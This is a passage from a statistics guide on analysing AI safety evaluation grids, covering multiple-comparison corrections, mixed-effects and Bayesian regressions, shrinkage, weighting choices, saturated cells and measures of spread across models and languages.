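Benjamini–Hochberg removed no correlations, because it corrects very little when most results are significant. Holm removed seven, including all three for Recovery. Harfi and colleagues take this as support for their claim that Recovery measures something the standard benchmarks do not.

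The Holm result is weak support for that claim, because a non-significant correlation can still be large, and a stricter correction leaves more correlations non-significant. After 26 significant results, the next p-value had to be below 0.005, which requires a correlation of about 0.65 with only 16 models. Recovery's correlations with the benchmarks averaged 0.51, which is not negligible. Harfi and colleagues' direct comparison is better evidence. The standard benchmarks' correlations with one another averaged 0.83, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two averages is 0.08 to 0.57.

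### The case against adjusting

Some statisticians and epidemiologists think corrections for multiple comparisons do more harm than good. The best-known objection is Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Rothman argues that reducing false findings increases the number of real effects missed. He also argues that routine correction presumes a "universal null hypothesis", that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas empirical science presumes that nature follows regular laws.

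*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that the meaning of a finding shouldn't depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. It recommends simply describing which tests they ran and why. The title of Savitz and Olshan (1998) states a narrower point: *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*.

Frane answers part of this by pointing out that Bonferroni and similar methods limit false findings even when only some of the effects are absent, so they don't depend on the universal null hypothesis, and they support statements about individual comparisons. The loss of real effects is harder to dismiss, since Bonferroni missed 27 of them in the example above. But leaving tests uncorrected can produce many false findings. Otero and colleagues cite an estimate by Sanderson and Ferro that 40% to 50% of uncorrected significant results in search engine research are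 probably false.

Rothman's position seems most reasonable when researchers test a few questions they had reasons to ask. It is much less convincing for a grid of 240 comparisons when the team will choose its headline after seeing the results.

The complaint that a result depends on which other tests were run has force in benchmark comparisons. Suppose methods A and B differ with p = 0.01. Three methods make three pairs, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.017, and A beats B. Adding a fourth method that performs about as well as the others makes six pairs and lowers the threshold to 0.0083, so the same data no longer show that A beats B. If the fourth method is much worse than the others, Holm's procedure rejects the null hypothesis for its three comparisons first. That leaves three pairs, so the threshold returns to 0.017 and A beats B again.

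This happens with real results. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) took two sets of four methods for classifying time series and showed that adding other methods to each set changed the Holm-corrected verdicts on pairs within the original four. Ismail Fawaz's thesis, *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2024), repeats the analysis and shows a starker case, in which replacing one rival with another reversed the ranking of two methods and made the difference between them significant. The 2023 paper concludes that researchers should control the risk of error for each pair and drop the correction. A less drastic remedy is to fix the list of methods in advance and publish the uncorrected p-values next to the corrected ones, so that a reader interested in only one pair can judge it alone.

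Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, raise a different objection, that a correction widens the interval around each estimate but leaves the estimate unchanged. In the example with 40 real effects of 15 points, the 13 that pass Bonferroni would show an average gain of about 20 points, so the findings would be real but exaggerated. Gelman and colleagues propose multilevel (also called mixed-effects) models, which pull noisy estimates towards one another. This corrects the exaggeration and makes the estimates more precise, especially when the true differences between groups are small, which is when false findings are the greatest worry. For a table of 240 estimates this is usually the better approach, but it relies on assumptions about how the effects vary, which the next section examines.

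### Which approach fits which claim

| Claim | Family | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Some cell fails | None needed | Verify the failure; no correction |
| The defence helps in at least one cell | Every comparison searched | Holm, or Romano–Wolf if cells share prompts |
| The defence helps on average | One test, chosen in advance | No correction |
| Every cell is safe | All cells, and all must pass | An uncorrected 95% upper bound in each |
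| A ranks above B | Every pair the paper could have reported | Shaffer or Romano–Wolf |

A team that claims every cell is safe only when each one passes its own test doesn't need to correct for the number of cells. Suppose "safe" means a failure rate below 2%, and one cell truly fails more often than that. The team makes a false claim only if that cell's upper bound falls below 2%, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other cells there are. But a team that lists only the languages that passed does need a correction, because it is choosing among its results.

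A sixth kind of statement lists the cells where the defence seems to make a difference, as leads for further study. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits this kind of list.

A false claim that the defence helps may lead a company to rely on it, whereas a false alarm about harm takes only a few more runs to check. A team can therefore reasonably apply the Holm correction to the benefits and flag every comparison in which the defended model does worse with p below 0.05. If the defence does nothing, this should produce about six false alarms. Repeating all six comparisons on new prompts would take 2,400 answers, or 2.5% of the number the grid has already used.

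## Estimating effects across models, languages and datasets with mixed-effects models

Gelman and colleagues recommend a mixed-effects model, which is a regression that estimates an average effect and how much that effect varies between models, prompts, languages or other groups. "Regression" is the clearer term here because "model" already means a language model. The invented team can fit one regression to all 96,000 answers instead of running 240 tests.

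### Building the regression term by term

Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so the regression predicts p, the probability of an unsafe answer. It works with the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), because a probability must stay between 0 and 1 and log-odds can take any value. The simplest version has an intercept and a method effect:

log-odds(unsafe) = β₀ + β₁D

D is 0 for the baseline and 1 for the defence. Failure rates of 30% and 24% give β₀ = −0.85 and β₁ = −0.31, so the defence multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by 0.74 (the odds ratio).

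This version treats all the answers as unrelated, although some prompts draw out harmful answers far more often than others. The next version gives each prompt its own intercept:

log-odds(unsafe) = β₀ + β₁D + u_prompt, with u_prompt ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The regression treats the 1,000 prompt intercepts as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread, σ. Both arms share a prompt's intercept, so including these intercepts is like comparing the arms prompt by prompt. Mandujano Reyes at first included an intercept only for each subject category, and the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points, about the same as if the models had answered different questions. Adding an intercept for each question within its category reduced the standard error to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

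Models and languages also differ in how often they produce failures, so each gets an intercept too:

log-odds(unsafe) = β₀ + β₁D + u_prompt + u_model + u_language

These three groups are crossed, so each has its own term. Prompts are nested within prompt sets, and adding an intercept for each set would account for some sets being harder than others.

So far the regression forces the defence to have the same effect on every model, but in the invented grid the changes run from −14 to +8 points. The last version lets the effect vary:

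log-odds(unsafe) = β₀ + (β₁ + b_model)D + u_prompt + u_model + u_language, with b_model ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Now β₁ is the average effect over a population of models and τ is the standard deviation of the effect between models. In the notation of lme4, a widely used package for the R language, this is:

`unsafe ~ defence + (1 | prompt) + (1 + defence | model) + (1 | language)`

The effect may well vary between languages and prompt sets too, and the team can add those terms in the same way.

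Log-odds are awkward to report because the same odds ratio can mean different changes in the failure rate. An odds ratio of 0.74 lowers a 50% failure rate to 42%, but a 5% rate only to 3.7%. The coefficient also depends on which other terms are in the model. A drop from 30% to 24% corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.74 without prompt intercepts, but about 0.62 with prompt intercepts that have a standard deviation of 2, because β₁ then describes the effect on a single prompt. A change in percentage points is a better headline figure. The team can calculate it by predicting the failure probability of every answer with and without the defence, then averaging the differences.

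### Fixed effects, random effects and intervals that are too narrow

An effect is fixed when the team estimates a separate value for each level and makes claims only about those levels. It is random when the team treats the levels as draws from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. The method is a fixed effect here because the team wants to know how well this particular defence works. Prompts are usually random because the team wants conclusions that apply beyond the 1,000 it tested.

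Psychologists learned this distinction from Herbert Clark's 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. They had been testing people on a few dozen words and drawing conclusions about language in general. Their analyses accounted for differences between people but not between words, so they could mistake an accidental difference between two word lists for a difference between two kinds of word.

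In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) argue that GSM-Symbolic, a well-known study of AI reasoning, made this mistake. The GSM-Symbolic researchers took 100 school mathematics questions and wrote 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Models of all kinds scored lower on the variants, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models, fitted a regression to each model's results with a random intercept for every question template, and found a significant drop for only eight.

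A separate test on each model has little power with only 100 original questions, so the other 12 models may also be affected. But the models shared those 100 questions, so anything odd about the questions would affect every model at once. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. When they allowed for this, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant.

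The same fallacy can occur with sampled answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that when researchers take one answer per prompt and ignore the randomness in sampling, their analysis attributes that randomness to other factors, so differences between prompts look larger than they are.

A random intercept for each model is not enough to support a claim about models in general. It accounts for some models failing more often than others, but not for the defence working better on some models than on others. Suppose the defence's effect averages zero across all models but varies between them with a standard deviation of 8 points. With only random intercepts, the standard error for the invented grid would be about 0.3 points, when it should be 3.3. The team would find a "significant" average effect in about 86% of such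 grids.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of source memory in six models, replaced its fixed effects for models with a random intercept as a check. It called the result more conservative because the random intercept treats the six models as a sample from a broader population. The interval for the main effect, that of conversation memory, stayed narrow (an odds ratio of 0.12 to 0.23). But the formula does not let that effect vary between models, so we can still infer little from the interval about the effect in a seventh model.

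Researchers have long disagreed about how many varying effects to include. Barr, Levy and colleagues argued in *Random Effects Structure for Confirmatory Hypothesis Testing* (2013) that researchers testing a hypothesis should include every varying effect that the design allows, because leaving them out produces too many false findings. Bates and colleagues replied in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015) that such regressions are often too complex for the data and fail to fit. Matuschek and colleagues (2017) added that these regressions also miss real effects when the variation is small, and recommended using the data to decide whether to simplify the model. In a safety grid, this is reasonable for minor terms, such as a defence effect that varies by prompt set, but not for the term on which the claim depends. Six models often provide too little evidence to show that an effect varies, so a rule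 that drops terms without clear support could drop b_model and make the interval far too narrow.

### Shrinkage

A mixed-effects regression estimates each cell partly from its own answers and partly from the average of its group. The noisier the cell, the more weight the average gets. This pull towards the average is called shrinkage. For a simple case it works like this:

shrunken estimate = group average + w × (cell result − group average), where w = s²/(s² + SE²)

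Here s is the standard deviation of the true effects within the group and SE is the standard error of the cell's result. Suppose the largest drop in the invented grid, 34 points, came from model A, whose average drop is 14 points. If the true effects in model A's 40 comparisons have a standard deviation of 4 points, w is 16/(16 + 21), or 0.43, and the estimate falls to 23 points. If the standard deviation is 6 points, the estimate falls to 27. Model A's average barely moves in either case, because averaging over 40 comparisons leaves little noise.

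This shrinkage corrects the exaggeration in a winning cell without new prompts, but it assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution, which has few extreme values. In safety work, the extreme cell may be the one that matters. Model F's worst cell failed on 61% of prompts, compared with an average of 26% for that model. If the true rates in F's cells have a standard deviation of 8 points, the regression would estimate about 56% for that cell from 200 prompts, but only 38% from 20. If the cell really does fail 61% of the time, the estimate from 20 prompts is 23 points too low. A paper should therefore report the raw rate beside the shrunken one, and the team should retest any extreme cell that has little data.

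### What six models can show

Suppose the true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 8 points. With six models, the average effect has a standard error of 8/√6, or 3.3 points, even with unlimited prompts. Because the team must estimate that standard deviation from only six values, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the average, or about ±8.4 points.

| Models tested | Standard error with unlimited prompts | 95% interval |
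|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 points | ± 20 points |
| 6 | 3.3 points | ± 8.4 points |
| 12 | 2.3 points | ± 5.1 points |
| 24 | 1.6 points | ± 3.4 points |

The estimate of the spread is very rough. The six changes in the invented grid have a standard deviation of 7.8 points, but the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 5 to 19. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* includes a similar warning about its six models.

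The estimate is less precise when the models are related. If the six consist of two models from each of three families, and the effects within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 3.3 to 4.0 points. Only three groups are then independent, so a cautious interval is about ±17 points.

These calculations treat a convenience sample of models as a random sample. Readers often care most about future models, which may differ systematically from today's. The calculations also assume a normal distribution, which is doubtful for six values when five are negative and one is +8.

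One defence of the random-effects interval is that it requires only that the team knows of no reason to expect the next model to respond differently from the models tested, which is a weaker assumption than random sampling. This may be plausible for another model of the same size and generation, but it is much less plausible for a model trained with ten times the computing power or a new method of safety training.

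The alternative is to claim something only about the six models, by name. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) takes results from language models to be "model-specific by default" when researchers use the models as tools. For the invented grid, the choice makes an enormous difference:

| Average change in failure rate for | Standard error | 95% interval |
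|---|---|---|
| These six defended copies | 0.3 points | −6.6 to −5.4 |
| The same six models, trained again with the same recipe | 1.3 points | −8.5 to −3.5 |
| Models in general | 3.2 points | −14 to +2 |
| One more model like these six | 8.4 points | −28 to +16 |

(The first row assumes independent answers, so the true interval is probably wider. The second assumes that training runs differ by 3 points.)

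The second row is the most defensible headline result, if the same sentence names the models and reports the harm to model F. The third and fourth rows belong beside it because they show how little we can infer about a new model from these six.

### Finding out where the variation lies

The estimated spreads are often as useful as the average effect. NIST's *New Report* summarizes the mixed-effects regressions that the agency fitted to the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks. Models averaged about 83% on two tasks from one benchmark, one with questions about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, models tended to answer each question consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the arguments, the questions were closer in difficulty, and models answered each one less consistently. In a safety test, the first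 pattern would mean that some prompts nearly always work, and a developer could study those prompts. The second would mean that many prompts work occasionally, so an attacker would only need to repeat them.

The intervals in NIST's summary also depend on which population of questions they describe. For accuracy over all questions like those in the benchmark, the mixed-effects regression gave similar estimates to simpler methods but narrower intervals. NIST attributes the narrower intervals to extra assumptions, which hold only if the regression describes the data well. For accuracy on the benchmark's questions alone, the usual error bar was too wide, because it treats those questions as a sample. Some pairs of models therefore differ significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the wider population of questions.

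A reader can't always tell from the word "hierarchical" which population an interval covers. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) grouped attack prompts by similarity of wording and estimated one success rate for each group. They found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. For one model and set of attacks, the estimate went from 31% (22% to 40%) to 26% (24% to 28%), so the interval narrowed, although one would expect the correction to widen it. The likely reason is that the regression averages over the groups in the test and has no term for other groups it might have contained. The narrow interval therefore covers only these groups, and the estimate gives each group equal weight however many prompts it has.

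Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, split up the variation in a large multilingual grid. They tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages by the count in the main text, or about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages by the count in the appendix. They fitted separate regressions to tests of knowledge and understanding and to tests of reasoning, with these results:

| Source of variation | Understanding | Reasoning |
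|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Benchmark × model | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Model × language | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Benchmark × language | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Sensitivity to word-splitting, by model | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Language, after allowing for its measured features | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Remaining noise | 6.3% | 13.8% |

A model that does well on one understanding benchmark usually does well on the next. On reasoning, the largest share of the variation in scores comes from different models being good at different benchmarks, and Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single multilingual reasoning score is misleading. A safety team could use the same breakdown to decide whether to report one average over prompt sets. The shares are rough because seven models are too few to estimate well how much models vary. For understanding, the estimated standard deviation between models is 15 points, but the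 data are compatible with values from about 10 to 33 points.

The row on word-splitting shows that an average effect can hide differences between models. Models break words into pieces before processing them, and into more pieces in some languages than in others. On average across models, the number of pieces had no clear effect on reasoning scores. When Uppadhyay and colleagues let the effect vary between models, it differed by about 6 points either way. They warn that with seven models, the regression shrinks these individual effects heavily.

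They left out one term, the interaction of model, benchmark and language, because they couldn't estimate it from a single accuracy score per combination. If a model scores 5 points lower than expected on one benchmark in Hindi, one score isn't enough to tell whether that is a real weakness or noise. Had they kept the number of correct answers and the number of questions, they could have calculated how much noise to expect and attributed the rest to the interaction. The invented team should therefore fit its regression to individual answers, or to counts such as 54 failures out of 200, and never to a table of percentages.

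With one answer per prompt, the team also can't tell whether model A always fails on a particular prompt in Zulu or failed once by chance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates noise between runs of an AI agent from differences between tasks by running each instance of a task several times. Repeated answers add little to the precision of an average, but they are the only way to estimate how much answers to the same prompt vary.

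### Separating a hard language from a badly translated prompt

If a model fails more often in Javanese than in English, the cause could be the model, the language or the particular prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. It is closely related to a mixed-effects regression. In words, their equation is:

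log-odds(safe) = sharpness of the prompt × [(model's robustness + its shift in this language) − (prompt's difficulty in English + language's difficulty + prompt's extra difficulty in this language)]

A prompt's sharpness is how well it distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

The data alone cannot separate all the terms in the equation. The researchers could add 1 to the difficulty of Javanese, subtract 1 from the extra difficulty of every prompt in Javanese, and get exactly the same predictions. They therefore chose as anchors the 40 of the 315 prompts that seemed to behave most alike across languages, and held their extra difficulty close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a "horseshoe" prior, which assumes that most extra difficulties are near zero and a few are large. (A prior is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which values are plausible.) Unlike a normal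 prior, a horseshoe barely shrinks large values toward zero, so it suits a grid where a few cells deviate greatly.

After subtracting the general difficulty of each language, Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder for models to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili. The share was 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. These shares depend on the anchors, because if the anchors are harder in Javanese, the regression will attribute that to the language's general difficulty. The researchers also read the prompts with the largest estimated extra difficulty and found six severe mistranslations in the test set.

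They also tested the regression's predictions on data it hadn't seen. The score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen safe answer above a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is chance:

| Data held out | Regression | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the results | 0.939 | 0.894 |
| A whole model family | 0.834 | 0.863 |

When a whole language was held out, the regression scored 0.875, while methods that relied on past results in that language fell to chance. On a new model family, the regression did worse than a lookup of how often each prompt had failed in each language. The grid was large but contained only five families, apparently too few to learn how families differ.

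### Priors matter most when groups are few

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The package fits Bayesian versions of these regressions, which combine the data with priors and give a range of plausible values for every term. It is designed for costly tests with fewer than 20 results per group.

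In their first example, one model got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. The average over all the questions is about 78%, close to the reasoning score because there were far more reasoning questions. The regression puts overall performance midway between the two scores, with an interval that spans both. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, and a team has to choose between them before it looks at the results.

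Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative. Their prior for the spread between kinds of task puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 4 percentage points at a failure rate of 30%. Coding and reasoning differed by 1.8 on that scale, and thousands of answers were enough to outweigh the prior. Six models would be too few to do the same. In the invented grid, the six effects have a standard deviation of 0.40 in log-odds, and the ordinary interval for the average odds ratio runs from 0.50 to 1.15, which includes 1, or no effect. Using the HiBayES prior for the spread between models would reduce the estimated spread to about 0.26 and narrow the interval to roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The defence would then seem to work on models in general, but only because the prior assumed that models respond alike.

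A team can notice this before fitting the regression by simulating grids from the priors alone, as Luettgau and colleagues recommend. If the simulated defences almost never help one model by 14 points and harm another by 8, the prior is too narrow. After fitting it, the team should refit the regression with a prior two or three times as wide and report both results.

In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely within the interval for the other. This rule is best avoided, because two models can count as equivalent only because one has hardly been tested. For example, a model that fails on 600 of 2,000 prompts (interval 28% to 32%) would count as equivalent to one that fails on 4 of 10 (about 17% to 69%). An equivalence test with a preset margin is sounder.

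*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 follow-up, compares four methods: ordinary confidence intervals, resampling single items, resampling whole groups, and hierarchical Bayesian regression. The first two gave biased estimates that could make models seem to differ when they don't. Resampling whole groups accounted for the structure, but its estimates shifted considerably with the amount of data. On a test of AI agents, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is an advantage when each task costs hundreds of dollars, but it doesn't prove the estimates are accurate, since a strong prior also keeps estimates stable.

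### Fitting, checking and reporting

Mixed-effects regressions often fail to fit, and what the team does next can change the result. The plan should therefore include the formula and the order in which the team will remove terms if the regression doesn't fit. It makes sense to remove the correlations between random effects first, then minor interactions. If the claim is about models in general, the team should keep the term that lets the effect vary by model.

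A mixed-effects model can fail to fit in several ways. The software may warn that it did not converge, meaning that it found no stable set of best values. Długosz and colleagues got this warning for several models and switched to resampling whole question templates 2,000 times. The two methods gave different significance results in several cases, including some where the original fit had produced no warning. The original method found two more significant drops than resampling did, and one of those came from a degenerate fit.

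A singular fit is easier to overlook. The software estimates one of the spreads as exactly zero, and the regression becomes an ordinary one. Mandujano Reyes saw this happen in simulated data that contained clusters, so an estimate of zero doesn't show that models respond alike.

When nothing more complicated will fit, the team can calculate the change for each model and put an ordinary t-interval around the mean of the six changes. In a balanced grid like the invented one, this gives almost the same answer as the full regression, so it is also a good check. If the two differ greatly, something is probably wrong with the regression formula.

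When data are sparse, Bayesian fits converge more reliably, which is one reason Uppadhyay and colleagues used them. But they need their own checks. The software runs several chains, which are independent searches through the plausible values. Luettgau and colleagues check that a statistic called R-hat is close to 1.00, which means that the chains agree, and that there are few or no "divergences", which are signs that a search went wrong.

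A regression can converge and still describe the data badly. To check the fit, the team simulates new grids from the fitted regression and compares them with the real one. For safety data, useful comparisons include the number of cells with no failures, the failure rate in the worst cell, and the share of prompts that always or never work. Luettgau and colleagues found a mismatch like the last one in a test of AI agents, where models mostly either passed a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt. A beta-binomial regression, which gives each combination of model, task and setting its own probability of success, fitted better. Safety grids with repeated answers will often need a beta-binomial regression too, since many jailbreaks in Chang and colleagues' study worked either nearly always or almost never on a given model.

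The paper should then report:

- the formula, the software, any priors, and every term removed along the way
- the average effect in percentage points, with a statement of which models, languages and prompts the interval covers
- the estimated spread of the effect between models, with its own interval and the number of models behind it
- each model's effect, raw and shrunken
- warnings from the software, and the results under a wider prior

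For the invented grid, two sentences can report most of this: "The defence lowered the mean failure rate across models A to F by 6 points, but raised the rate for model F by 8 points. The effect had a standard deviation of 7.8 points between models (95% interval 5 to 19), so these results do not show whether the defence would help a seventh model."

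## Averages, spread and worst cases as summaries of a grid

The 6-point average in the invented grid gives all 240 comparisons equal weight. The team could also have weighted every prompt equally, taken the median, counted the cells that improved, or reported the worst cell. These summaries measure different things, and the choice can change which of two methods looks better.

### Seven summaries of six cells

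Suppose another team tests two defences, X and Y, on three models. One of its prompt sets has 900 prompts and the other has 100. These are the failure rates:

| Model and prompt set | Baseline | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, large set | 30% | 24% | 18% |
| K, small set | 50% | 24% | 36% |
| L, large set | 28% | 20% | 16% |
| L, small set | 40% | 30% | 32% |
| M, large set | 20% | 22% | 16% |
| M, small set | 12% | 0% | 8% |

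The same results give these summaries:

| Summary | Baseline | X | Y | Better defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over cells | 30.0% | 20.0% | 21.0% | X |
| Mean over prompts | 26.8% | 21.6% | 17.5% | Y |
| Median cell | 29% | 23% | 17% | Y |
| Cells better than baseline | – | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Y |
| Average rank among the three | 2.83 | 1.67 | 1.50 | Y |
| Spread of the gain between models (standard deviation) | – | 5.6 points | 4.6 points | Y |
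| Worst cell | 50% | 30% | 36% | X |

Noise accounts for some of this disagreement. If prompts are independent, X's 1-point lead in the mean over cells has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it is too small to distinguish from zero. Y's 4-point lead in the mean over prompts has a standard error of about 1.0 point.

The median doesn't show how bad the worst cells are. If Y had failed on 90% of the small set for model K instead of 36%, its median would still be 17%. The share of cells improved also doesn't show the size of each change, and a useless defence will improve about half the cells by chance.

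Average rank also depends on which other methods are in the table. X and Y each beat the other in three cells, so they would tie without the baseline, which breaks the tie by beating X in one cell. The mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a method beats, averaged over datasets, has the same weakness. *fev-bench* (2025) proves that it always gives the same order as average rank. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives an example with two models that score 10, 10, 10 and 12, 12, 8. The second model wins on two of the three datasets, but adding a model that scores 9, 9, 9 makes their win rates equal. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that a model's win rate can fall while its own scores stay the same. Ranks are useful when datasets have incompatible scales, but failure rates all share one scale, so ranks are rarely necessary in a safety grid.

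### Weights

Y has the better mean over prompts because 90% of the prompts are in the large set, where Y is better for every model. Weighting by prompt gives the largest dataset the most influence on the result. This is reasonable if the number of prompts in each dataset matches how people use the model, but dataset sizes more often reflect which prompts were easy to collect.

Weighting the sets equally is also a choice, so it helps to calculate the weight at which the ranking flips. X is better if requests like those in the large set make up less than 58% of use, and Y is better above that. A company that knows its own traffic can compare it with this threshold.

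*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a government exercise that tested two models in ten languages. It lists 251 jailbreaking prompts, 148 on privacy and 100 in each of three other categories. These sizes mattered because the models did worst on jailbreaking, the largest category. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 60% of the jailbreaking prompts and 90% of the rest. Its average is 79% if every prompt counts equally and 84% if every category does.

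A similar choice affects the overall result in *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), which tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. A quarter of the prompts are harmless controls, and each of the other eight categories supplies about a tenth. The overall share of safe answers, 50.5%, would probably be lower if every category counted equally, because models mostly answered the controls safely.

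*Prompt2Skill* (2026), a study of automatically written instructions for models, states its weighting unusually clearly. It weights 19 model-benchmark pairs equally and notes that one model has fewer benchmarks than the others. It also warns that its 36.1% gain is an average of relative changes, so a pair with a low baseline can contribute a lot to it.

### Missing and saturated cells

Suppose Y's run on the small set for model K crashed. Y's average over the remaining cells is 18.0%, which looks better than X's 20.0%. Leaving out Y's worst result lowered its average by 3 points. Comparing the defences only on the five cells they share is fairer, but Y still looks better, with 18.0% to X's 19.2%.

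Cells are seldom missing at random. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) attributes missing cells to the cost of running models and the computing power benchmarks need, and both tend to remove particular kinds of cell. In the government exercise, translators had only parts of the test ready in some languages. Cantonese had 148 of the 699 prompts and none of the jailbreaking ones, so a Cantonese average would leave out the hardest category. Vij and colleagues say they may have excluded such languages from the headline figures. Excluding them is safer than averaging whatever results exist.

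The team can also check how much a missing cell could matter by filling it with 0% and then with 100%. Y's mean could then be anywhere from 15% to 32%, so the five remaining cells aren't enough to rank the arms. In a grid of 240 comparisons, one missing cell can move an arm's mean by at most 0.4 percentage points.

A cell is saturated when its rate is 0% or 100%, so it can't show a difference in one direction. Suppose X scored 0% on the small set for model M because the provider turned on a filter during that run that blocked every prompt. Without that cell, the means are 24.0% for X and 23.6% for Y, which reverses their order again.

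Averaging relative changes makes the problem worse. X's average relative reduction is 36%, compared with 31% for Y, but X's figure includes the saturated cell, where avoiding 12 failures on 100 prompts counts as a 100% reduction. Without that cell, the averages are 23% for X and 30% for Y. A geometric mean of the failure rates would be worse still, because a single zero makes the mean zero. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of the software around AI agents, notes this property of its own index, where zero is the worst possible score. In a table of failure rates, however, it would make X look perfect.

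Cells saturated in every arm shrink the difference between two means but can't reverse their order. *AIR-BENCH Live* leaves out the two models whose providers' filters blocked everything, and reports a mean drop in safety of 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, between English and all four languages. Including those models would reduce the drop to 0.02.

Whether to leave out saturated cells depends on the claim. A filter is part of the product a customer uses, so its blocks count in a claim about the product, but they reveal little about how the model behaves. A 0% cell should always stay in if the model read and refused every request. A paper should report how many cells are saturated and why, and give the result with and without them.

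### Averages that hide opposite effects

If the first invented team had tested only models D and F, the average change would have been half a point, because the defence lowered D's failure rate by 7 points and raised F's by 8. A reader would conclude that the defence does nothing, when it helps one model and harms the other.

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten AI agents under social pressure and varied how many received a safety instruction. In English, giving the instruction to all ten agents instead of none lowered an index of harmful group behaviour by 1.8 standard deviations. In Japanese, it raised the index by 0.8. The average of the two is a drop of about 0.5, which matches neither language's result.

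The Japanese result is less certain than the English one. There were 15 runs per condition, the interval extends almost to zero, and this part of the work was exploratory. In a later test on three model families, the English benefit appeared in all of them but the Japanese harm did not.

A small overall gap can also hide larger gaps within categories, and some of those are real. In the government exercise, the acceptability of the models' French and English answers differed by about 1% overall, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on private information and 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaking. The French advantage is probably noise, since it amounts to two or three answers out of 36 prompts. The English advantage deserves more attention because it amounts to 20 to 25 answers out of 251.

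The mean drop of 0.03 in *AIR-BENCH Live* averages changes ranging from −0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to +0.03 for two DeepSeek models. These figures understate the gap between English and other languages, because a quarter of the prompts in the "all languages" score are English. Comparing English with only the other three languages multiplies every change by 4/3, which makes the mean drop nearly 0.04 and the range −0.16 to +0.04. With 670 English prompts, the standard error of one model's gap is roughly 0.02 if the answers are independent. The drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash is therefore well beyond chance, but the DeepSeek gains could be noise, so a range from negative to positive doesn't by itself show that effects have opposite signs.

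An average can also fail to represent any of the models. In *IndicSafe*, the share of safe answers ranged from 5% for Qwen 1.5 to 84% for Grok-3, and no model was within 5 points of the overall 50.5%.

### Measuring spread

A paper that reports an average should also report the spread, but the observed spread is always partly noise. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10% in each of eight languages, and the team tests 200 different prompts per language. On average, the highest observed rate will be about 13% and the lowest about 7%, a gap of 6 points even though the true rates are the same.

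Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual measures of disparity between groups all have this upward bias. The bias grows when the same data are split into more groups, so a model can seem to treat languages less equally than age groups only because there are more languages. Their correction is to subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance:

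true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average of the squared standard errors

If the eight languages had an observed standard deviation of 4 points and a standard error of 2.1 points each, the corrected standard deviation would be √(16 − 4.5), or 3.4 points. (The mixed-effects models described earlier make a similar correction.)

Bootstrapping makes the bias worse because resampling adds more noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with a model that was equally accurate for every group. The ordinary 95% bootstrap interval for the variance never contained the true value of zero, even when they applied the correction above to each resample. Subtracting roughly twice the sampling variance in each resample raised coverage to between 93% and 99.7% across four scenarios. On real census data, this larger correction removed apparent disparities by race and age in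 a model's true positive rate.

A small spread doesn't show that a model is safe either. In *IndicSafe*, Qwen 1.5's rate of safe answers varied the least across languages, but it rarely answered safely in any of them.

### The worst cell

The worst observed cell has the same problem as the best one, whose exaggeration an earlier section measured. If the true failure rate is 10% everywhere, the worst observed rate will average:

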